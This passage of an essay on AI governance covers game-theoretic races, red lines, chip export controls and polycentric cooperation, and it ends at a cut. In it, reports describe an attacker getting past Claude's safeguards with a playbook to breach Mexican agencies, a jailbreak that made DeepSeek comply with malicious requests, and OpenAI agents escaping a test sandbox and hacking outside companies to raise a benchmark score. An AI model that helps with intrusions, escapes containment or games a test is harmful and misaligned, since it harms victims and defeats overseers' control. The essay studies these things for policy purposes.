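# Which AI problems need cooperation among many governments and companies, and which harms should not be open to compromise

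## What do cooperation, compromise and red lines mean in AI governance?

AI governance is the mix of laws, treaties, company policies and technical standards that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and people use them nearly everywhere. A government that wants protection from their misuse usually has to bargain for some of it with companies and governments elsewhere. This raises the questions of which problems need many governments and companies to act together, and whether some harms are too grave to bargain over.

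A break-in at Mexican government agencies illustrates how widely responsibility can spread. Starting in December 2025, an unknown attacker used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, to get into government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that discovered the intrusion, counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit later counted nine agencies over two and a half months, according to Live Science. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit also published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make the breach sound large. But Anthropic confirmed that the attacker got past Claude's safeguards.

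The model came from the United States, and the chips such models run on come mostly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them to American companies' designs. The victims were in Mexico. Who could have prevented it?

Anthropic probably had the best chance of stopping the attack. Claude resisted at first, and when told to delete logs, it warned that honest security testers don't need to hide their actions. The attacker then stopped arguing and got past the safeguards by supplying a detailed playbook. Stronger safeguards might have prevented this. Mexico also had a chance, since the attacker exploited at least 20 specific vulnerabilities. The US government could in principle have restricted access to the model, though its first known order of that kind came only in June 2026. TSMC could do almost nothing about chips it had already sold for ordinary commercial use.

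Stopping attacks of this kind, however, is much harder than stopping this one. When Claude fell short, the attacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT (Gambit says it helped; OpenAI says its tools refused). Even if both companies had shut the attacker out, the attacker could have used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Researchers could not always tell which model the hackers used, but the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are popular with the hackers, and Anthropic can't ban anyone from using those.

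### Who holds power over frontier AI

A centre of power is any body whose decisions alone can change how people build or use AI. In late 2026 perhaps nine matter, if each industry or type of organisation counts as one, and some have much more power than others.

The leading developers have the most direct control. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. A developer alone can decide what to train a model on, whom to serve and whether to release it. Moonshot, for instance, removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights (the model's numerical values), according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

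That restraint achieved little. In December the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated corporate networks and found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the full attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks. The networks had no human defenders, so the test doesn't establish that either model could break into a well-guarded company. Moonshot arguably kept its word not to push the frontier, because two OpenAI models had already got through a harder network that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed. But anyone can download Kimi, even though Anthropic restricts access to a model with similar hacking ability.

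The United States can make an American model unavailable worldwide, at least for a while. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the country and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Such an order would have little effect on a Chinese model that people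 have already downloaded.

China is building a similar power over what its companies send abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not API access, where foreign customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers.

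The European Union has few frontier developers but a very large market, so it can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. Its AI Act bans some practices, including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation. The EU has little control over models built and used elsewhere.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few firms, which gives each of them unusual influence. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Any of the three could hold back a new developer by refusing to sell, though in practice governments make much of that decision through export licences. Suppliers have little control over what the chips compute after delivery.

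Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and resell access to other companies' models. They can cut off a customer, which would severely disrupt a developer without its own data centres but would not affect a hacker running a downloaded model on a few of their own machines.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write the technical definitions and test procedures that laws and contracts later refer to. They can settle what "safe enough" means in a given industry, but they cannot make anyone comply.

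The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measure what models can do but cannot block a release. In July 2026 they jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on an earlier Moonshot model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Less than five months later, its successor matched Mythos 5. The tests differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a reassuring evaluation clearly goes out of date quickly.

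Civil society groups have the least formal power, but they can expose, criticise and propose. For example, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call, a new international declaration, as too weak.

### Multilateral, multi-stakeholder and polycentric

People who want these bodies to work together use several words for it, and the words describe quite different things.

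Multilateral cooperation takes place only among states, usually through treaties or international organisations. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on AI and human rights, is an example. Companies may lobby over such a treaty but can't join it, and it applies to them only through the laws of the states that join.

In multi-stakeholder cooperation, governments, companies, researchers and civil society work together. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records that nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026. The United States and China did not sign. Including companies is useful because a developer can make promises about its own models that no foreign ministry could deliver, but it also means that companies help write the promises that are supposed to restrain them.

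Polycentric governance is rule-making by many independent authorities that adjust to one another, with none in overall charge. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on the balance of power among governments, companies and others in the age of AI, describes authorities that work at different scales and have overlapping jurisdictions. It argues that redundancy makes such a system resilient and diversity lets it adapt. The treatment of hacking-capable models in 2026 roughly fits this description. The US government issued an order, the Chinese government drafted a control list, Moonshot removed some of its training data, and two government institutes ran tests, with nobody coordinating all of them. Moonshot did adjust somewhat to others, setting its own limit by how far the most advanced models had already progressed.

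"Multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder" describe who takes part in an agreement. A polycentric system may contain many agreements or none, and an authority in it can act without waiting for the others.

### Red lines, thresholds and ordinary rules

Most rules about AI weigh risks against benefits. For example, a model that answers detailed questions about viruses is useful to vaccine researchers but could also be useful to someone planning an attack. An ordinary rule would require the developer to take reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable would depend on how much legitimate research the precautions obstruct. If the benefits grow, the rule can loosen.

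A threshold is a measurable level of capability or risk at which a stated duty begins. For example, regulators might require a developer to add specified safeguards or halt development once tests show that its model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Such help is usually called CBRN uplift, a term that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer whose model passes the threshold may often carry on once it has done what the rule requires. In the ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify such thresholds, as levels of risk that developers must not pass without effective mitigation.

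A red line is a prohibition that its makers intend to keep no matter what they are offered to break it. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" and divides them into uses and behaviours. Red lines on uses restrict what people may do with AI. For example, no one may deploy it for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. Red lines on behaviours apply to how the system is designed. A developer would have to build a system that never gives an unauthorised user actionable help with a biological weapon, however the user asks, and demonstrate this before release. This requirement would apply no matter how many vaccine researchers it inconvenienced.

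Even specialists treat red lines and thresholds as the same thing. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, refers to technical "red lines" or "risk thresholds" as though the terms were interchangeable. The difference matters in a negotiation. Parties can bargain over where a threshold sits and what duty it triggers without giving it up, but a red line stops being one once they start bargaining over what they would accept in exchange for an exception.

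Whether a strict ban is a red line depends on whether its makers would give it up for a good enough offer. China's October draft puts 14 technologies, not all of them AI, on a prohibited list and 26 on a restricted list, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies can export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules, but they can't export prohibited ones at all. Even so, governments routinely revise these lists and can relax them as part of a trade deal. Sweeping bans can also be short-lived. The American order on Fable 5 was extremely broad, and it lasted less than three weeks.

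### Two claims in tension

The case for broad cooperation rests on the claim that some AI problems can be addressed only if many governments and companies act together. The Paris Call asserts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. This may be wrong or exaggerated. If the United States and China, or a single chip supplier, could handle a problem, a coalition of dozens would be largely symbolic.

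Cooperation requires bargaining, but the case for firm prohibitions rests on the claim that some harms must not be bargained over. That case would fail if nobody could define those harms clearly enough to prohibit them, or if allowing no exceptions put people in more danger than allowing a few well-chosen ones.

Each claim is plausible by itself, but the two are hard to combine because of compromise, an agreement in which each side gives up part of what it wants or thinks is right. A larger coalition includes more parties who want different things, so it needs more compromise to hold together, while every red line rules out something a party might have wanted to trade.

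Suppose ten states agree to prohibit AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. An eleventh state, with a large share of the world's computing power, will join only if the others exempt its military laboratories. It is a hold-out, a party whose participation matters and that refuses to join. The ten could offer it a side payment, something of value on another matter such as trade or access to chips. If it accepts, the prohibition stays intact. If it will accept only the exemption, the ten must choose between a rule that doesn't bind the state where much of the danger lies and a rule that all eleven sign but that doesn't apply in the laboratories the others were worried about.

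The conflict between compromise and red lines is sharper in some cases than in others. *The Digital Gorilla* distinguishes problems that need international coordination, chiefly preventing catastrophic concentrations of power, from issues where societies do better to experiment. A coalition that sets two or three prohibitions and leaves its members wide freedom on everything else still has plenty to negotiate over, while one that sets thirty may rule out most of the bargains that would have brought in the holdouts.

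## Which AI problems can no single government or company solve?

How many governments and companies have to agree depends on the problem. One space agency could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but one country that fails to vaccinate can keep a disease circulating and leave all the others at risk. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) uses this difference to classify global public goods. These are benefits that reach every country once someone supplies them, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest.

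Some of these goods need only one capable actor's best effort. A country that builds an asteroid defence protects everyone, including those who paid nothing. But capable states may all fail to build one because each would rather another paid, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*.

Weakest-link problems need cooperation from everyone who could spoil the result. Polio, for example, can spread again from the last country where it survives, so eradication has to succeed there too.

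Other results, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the sum of efforts. The large emitters have to take part, but small ones can stay out. Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Countries are tempted to let others cut emissions for them.

Barrett also covers mutual restraint, or agreement on what states should not do. This needs the participation of every state that is both able and tempted to do what is banned. A ban on nuclear tests, for example, requires nothing of a country without a bomb programme. Common standards, such as the international system of time, are easier because they need only enough participants to make joining worthwhile. A country that kept its own clock would mostly inconvenience itself. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concluded that states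 struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce their agreements, but coordinate fairly easily.

AI problems often combine several of these, as safety research does. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes a joint international safety project, treats this research as a public good that may be underfunded by default. Discovering a way to detect deception in AI models is a best-effort problem, because one laboratory can find a method and publish it. Getting developers to use the method is a weakest-link problem, because it protects nobody from the models of a company that ignores it.

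Anomaly also criticises Barrett for stretching the idea too far, for instance by treating human rights as a global public good. The criticism is useful for AI because the severity of a harm doesn't determine how many parties must cooperate to prevent it. A government that uses AI to spy on its own citizens may be doing something terrible, but it can stop without anyone's help.

### A race between two developers

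Racing is the AI problem people most often describe as a failure of cooperation, and a simple game shows when that description fits. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one is fast, it earns 5 and the careful one earns 1, because customers and investors go to whoever is ahead. If both are fast, neither gains a lead and each earns 2. Each fast developer also adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by L. On average, one fast developer lowers each payoff by 0.1L, and two lower it by 0.2L.

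| Loss in a disaster (L) | Both careful | Fast, with a careful rival | Careful, with a fast rival | Both fast | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Chicken |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −4 | Care is always best |

At L = 5, each developer does better by going fast. If its rival is careful, it gets 4.5 instead of 3, and if its rival also goes fast, it gets 1 instead of 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers go fast and get 1 each, when both would have got 3 by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help much, because a developer gains 1.5 by breaking it while its rival stays careful. A penalty above 1.5 would solve the problem if someone could detect the breach and impose the penalty.

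At L = 15 the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A developer still does better by going fast if its rival is careful (3.5 rather than 3), but it does better by being careful if its rival goes fast (−0.5 rather than −1). Each developer therefore wants to be the first to commit to going fast, perhaps by signing chip contracts it can't escape, so that the other gives way. If neither can tell who will yield, in equilibrium each goes fast half the time, and both do so a quarter of the time. The temptation to go fast is smaller than before, though, and a penalty just above 0.5 would remove it.

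At L = 30, taking care is the best choice against either kind of rival, so nobody needs an agreement. The best choice changes at L = 10 and L = 20.

So the case for a pact is weaker when the danger is overwhelming, as long as both developers know it. In practice they disagree about L. Suppose one puts it at 30 and the other at 5. The first stays careful, the second goes fast, and the chance of disaster is still 10 percent.

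### Bystanders

Most countries have no frontier developer. The game can include ten of them as bystanders, each of which makes no moves but loses L in a disaster. If L = 5 and both developers go fast, each developer still gains 1 on average, while each bystander loses 1. Together, the developers gain 2 and the bystanders lose 10. The developers still make the same choices, because their payoffs don't include the bystanders' losses.

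The developers may also have less to lose than anyone else. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in a disaster every country might lose 30 and the company only 5, which would leave the company still in a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a similar assumption in its model of an AI race, where a disaster harms the two firms only by ending their profits. The paper notes that firms would slow down more readily if they counted the losses to society.

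*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's view that the parties best placed to regulate AI are the least inclined to do it. In November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that most states had had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

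Some of them do have a move. The European Union, unlike Liberia, could make access to its market conditional on care. If losing that market reduced a developer's payoff by more than 1.5, the dilemma at L = 5 would disappear.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter

The reassuring result at L = 30 depends on assuming that two fast developers are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tests this kind of assumption in a two-player game about whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage from both players adds up, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 3/2 neither player wants to start.

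Conitzer then assumes that one player's risk doesn't add to the other's, perhaps because the technology either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. He compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour is already burning candles, yours make no difference to whether the house survives. At r = 3/2 there are now two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both go ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the right choice depends on whether you trust the other player.

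The same change to the game above undoes the result at L = 30. If two fast developers cause a single 10 percent risk between them, a developer with a fast rival gets −1 by going fast and −2 by being careful. Going fast remains better by 1 however large L becomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that, in the race to human-level AI, a catastrophe that everyone shares cancels out when competitors compare their options, so making it worse needn't deter them.

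The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, as Conitzer suggests. To the extent that the risks overlap, fear will make a developer hold back only if the developer has good reason to think its rival is holding back too.

Real developers also choose their speed repeatedly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed pace and the danger starts when the best AI gets ahead of it. The firms race when risk is low, and at medium risk they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. High risk rules out a strategy of racing whatever happens. But if the firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, it is an equilibrium for both to race at every level of risk. In much of the medium-risk range, pacing then remains an equilibrium only if the delay before deployment is short.

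Falling behind seems to make unsafe development more likely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race in which the unsafe choice is tempting in every round. If both players are always unsafe, each expects 68 points before counting the risk of losing everything, compared with 59 if both are always safe. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent, both do better by always being safe.

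### A race among many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For each team, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

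If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level with n teams is μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face an 80 percent chance. If the two teams halve their enmity (e), their risk falls to zero.

Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so extra teams add no danger of their own, unlike the fast developers in the two-player game. They still increase the risk, because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness. The model also has no L, but enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. A worse disaster therefore has the same effect as lower enmity and makes the teams more careful, as it does in the two-player game.

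Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67 percent if they also learn each other's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* extends the model and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only when small leads largely decide who wins. When small leads matter less, openness helps, because teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

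### Sorting the problems

A useful test for any AI problem is to ask whether one country's people would be safe if that country did everything right and no other country did anything. If not, the next step is to find out whose carelessness could hurt them.

| Problem | Kind | Who has to take part | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing on frontier capability | Mutual restraint | Every developer at or near the frontier, and the US and Chinese governments | Whoever keeps going while the others slow down takes the lead |
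| CBRN uplift | Weakest link | Every developer whose model could give substantial help | An attacker can choose the least guarded model |
| AI-driven cyberattacks | Weakest link for attack tools, sum of efforts for defence | Developers, software makers and network owners | Attackers switch models, but each repaired flaw protects everyone who uses the software |
| Loss of control | Weakest link | Every developer able to build such a system | A system that escapes one company can do damage anywhere |
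| Incident warnings | Sum of efforts, helped by common standards | Most large developers and national authorities | Each report helps, as long as others can interpret it |
| Release of open model weights | Mutual restraint | Every developer able to match the model in question | One release supplies everyone, and nobody can recall it |
| Cross-border influence operations | Sum of efforts | AI companies, social media platforms and the target countries | Each can remove some of the material |
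| Autonomous weapons | Mutual restraint | The main military powers and arms exporters | Each fears limiting itself while a rival doesn't |
| Unequal access to compute | Not a true public good | Any state or company with computing power to share | A chip that one customer is using is unavailable to the next |

Almost none of these problems requires every government to cooperate. Even a weakest-link problem involves only those who can build a dangerous model. For frontier racing, that means perhaps a dozen companies and two governments. The number will grow as today's frontier capabilities get cheaper, which is a reason to act while it is small.

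Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. The signatories described a prisoner's dilemma in which competitive pressure prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

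According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic expects that this would mainly change which laboratory was ahead. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which would rather not stop, but the game at L = 5 supports it.

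Laboratories with weak safeguards against CBRN uplift are fairly easy to find. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed results for CBRN risks. It also cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a laboratory may test without publishing the results. But if one of these models could give someone real help with a biological weapon, strict safeguards at Anthropic would not prevent that.

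Loss of control has already affected outside companies on a small scale. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two of them, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could have prevented this alone with better containment, but neither Hugging Face nor any other developer could have made it do so.

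A country can do more on its own against cyberattacks. Mexico could have repaired the flaws that its attacker exploited. But a country that secures its own government networks may still depend on a bank or cloud provider elsewhere. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, cites a warning from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, that so many financial institutions now rely on the same few models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness could spread rapidly.

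Incident warnings ought to be the easiest item on the list. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister call for developers to monitor and report incidents, and for independent tests against agreed thresholds. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common testing standards, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). If Barrett is right about coordination, states should be able to agree on a reporting format. Getting companies to report honestly is harder, because reporting an incident embarrasses the company and mostly benefits others.

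Autonomous weapons fit the prisoner's dilemma closely. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on standard games from game theory, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating over such weapons with the country's main rival. The minister's country already flies prototype strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. Both countries would be better off with a verifiable limit than in an arms race, but either could gain a decisive edge by accelerating alone.

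Countering influence operations requires less cooperation. Guterres' suggested remedies include action by technology companies and meeting people in person to rebuild trust. A country can organise the in-person meetings itself.

Unequal access to compute differs from the other problems because chips are ordinary private goods. Any country or company with plenty of them can reduce the inequality by sharing, without waiting for a treaty. This also makes compute a good incentive to offer a country or company that refuses to join an agreement.

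### What one country can do alone

A single government can easily solve some of the AI issues that affect people most directly. A country that sets sensible rules for AI in its schools benefits even if its neighbours set none. Its education ministry decides what teachers may use and how pupils sit exams. If a foreign supplier won't meet its conditions, the ministry can buy from someone else or go without.

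A single government can also act against hiring discrimination by software. The employer, the applicant and the court are usually in the same country, so the government can require employers to check their software for bias and punish those that don't, wherever the software came from.

Liability is slightly harder, since a victim may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer or from whoever published an open-weight model. But a government can usually hold the local hospital or company that used the system responsible for choosing a safe one. Countries may want to align these rules to make trade easier, but they don't have to.

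### Would a few chip-controlling states be enough?

The chip supply chain poses the strongest challenge to broad cooperation. If advanced AI needs chips that only a few allied countries can produce, those countries could decide who builds it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

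These controls seem to slow Chinese developers down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Other estimates of the gap are smaller. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, takes its figure from a Mozilla report, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent. These estimates measure different things, but none suggests that China can no longer compete.

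One reason is that companies can get around export controls on AI chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can rent chips it is barred from buying in a Southeast Asian data centre. On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). If Grunewald is right, the states that control chip exports have a lot of leverage they aren't using.

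Even a perfectly enforced chip embargo wouldn't slow the race among American developers, who can buy all the chips they can afford. It also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded, or prevent the use of drones that select their own targets, since these don't need a data centre.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments later want to use chips for verification. A country that can't buy American chips can hardly agree to use them to monitor its training runs.

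Countries outside the club object to being left out. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against a "petty us-vs-them clique", and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for a system with the United Nations at its core. Bystanders can reasonably demand a say in decisions that could badly harm them. But giving them a say wouldn't by itself stop anybody from racing, and a small club can act sooner. The smallest group that could plausibly stop a race in frontier training is the chip-controlling states plus China.

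### Would one leader with a safe margin be better than a pact?

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI. It argues that when the race is close, companies release models without proper safety measures and governments hesitate to regulate. Such a lead would give them time to be careful and a stronger position in negotiations with China.

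Racing to the Precipice lends this some support. In its model, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But the lead in the model is over the next team, which may be in the same country. An American lead over China gives OpenAI no lead over Anthropic. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all American competitors. For a national lead to result in more caution, the US government would have to restrain its own developers too.

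The American lead is also still smaller than Anthropic's target. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months at least, and even Ahmed's figure of nine months would fall short. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) adds that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones, so the country with the best models may not have the most widely used ones.

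A leader also might not use its lead to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is far ahead of safety research keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes, and points out that in one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams make the race safer when capability matters a great deal.

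*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the race to human-level AI on more practical grounds, arguing that trying to win makes opponents more likely to race.

For some dangers, a lead in AI only delays the problem. Suppose an American company builds a model that could seriously help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and keeps it locked down. If a Chinese company releases a similar model 18 months later, the world has had 18 months to prepare. That time could be very valuable, but safety still depends on the least careful developer.

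An equally serious weakness of a pact is that nobody has built the means to verify it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* expresses doubt that anyone could do so in time, and Anthropic itself admits that earlier arms control regimes took decades to develop. But governments can pursue both a lead and a pact. The American think tank IFP recommends measures to keep the US ahead, and also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification.

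### Would domestic law do most of the work?

Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so the laws of those two countries could cover almost all of them. National governments also have legal powers that international bodies lack. The American order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, which no UN resolution could have done. Even a successful treaty would depend on national regulators to inspect companies and punish violations.

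When a danger comes from one company's carelessness, as with OpenAI's escaped agents, a good domestic law may be enough, and it would protect people in other countries too. The main obstacle is often speed. In June 2026, Amodei worried that the first policy steps were at least a year behind the technology.

Racing is different because governments are competing too. Anthropic warns that they could become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The players in the two-player game are then the US and Chinese governments instead of the developers, and passing a strict law is the careful move. If both governments thought the danger was as great as L = 30, and that each country's racing added to it, both might legislate without an agreement. Otherwise, each would want to know that the other was enforcing its law, and it couldn't learn this from the statutes because a company can hide a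 training run.

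## Does cooperation among many independent authorities work?

The race between two developers goes badly partly because the game assumes that the players choose once, without talking, and that nobody can enforce a promise. Theorists long made similar assumptions about fisheries, forests and the atmosphere, and predicted that people would ruin whatever they shared unless an outside authority stopped them. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career checking that prediction against how people behave. She reported in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) that many people did free ride, but a surprisingly large number cooperated.

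### Ostrom's case for many authorities

Some of Ostrom's best evidence came from studies of police departments. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she describes how her research group compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods. The group never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than smaller ones in the same area. In a later study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated each other's services. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also got more done with the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few. These findings contradicted the view of many scholars in the 1950s that the overlapping local governments in American metropolitan areas were chaotic.

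Small authorities know local conditions, and when several of them try different things, each can copy what works. They can also monitor each other. Larger authorities are still useful for dealing with places that contribute nothing, stopping local tyrants and paying for research that no town could afford. Ostrom also thought a climate treaty was necessary, but she objected to doing nothing until there was one.

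Cooperation of this kind depends on trust. People will make sacrifices for a shared benefit if they believe most of the others are doing the same. They come to believe this by dealing with each other repeatedly and seeing who keeps their word. People then have a reason to protect a good reputation, which makes their promises more credible. Even governments rely on trust, because a law is much easier to enforce when citizens think it is fair and believe that others obey it.

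Ostrom lists several conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- People have reliable information about the costs and benefits of what they do.
- They value the shared resource and think long-term.
- They want a reputation for returning cooperation.
- They can talk to at least some of the others.
- They can informally monitor and punish each other, and consider this appropriate.
- They have leaders and a record of solving problems together.

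Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, their leaders can talk to each other, and they need the good opinion of researchers who could easily go to a rival. But they disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a company that expects someone to win the race within a few years has less reason to protect its long-term reputation. Monitoring is probably the biggest gap, because OpenAI can't see what Moonshot is training the way villagers can see how many cows a neighbour has put on the common pasture.

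Climate change also suits Ostrom's argument better than AI does, because cuts in emissions add up. Oberlin College cut electricity use in its dormitories by 32 percent through feedback, education and incentives. This helped the climate slightly, whatever other colleges did, and presumably lowered the bills. Repairs to security flaws also add up, but safeguards against CBRN uplift don't, because preventing it is a weakest-link problem.

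The evidence for polycentric governance is also thinner than its popularity suggests. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues warn in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume it works and that the research has critical gaps.

### Regime complexes

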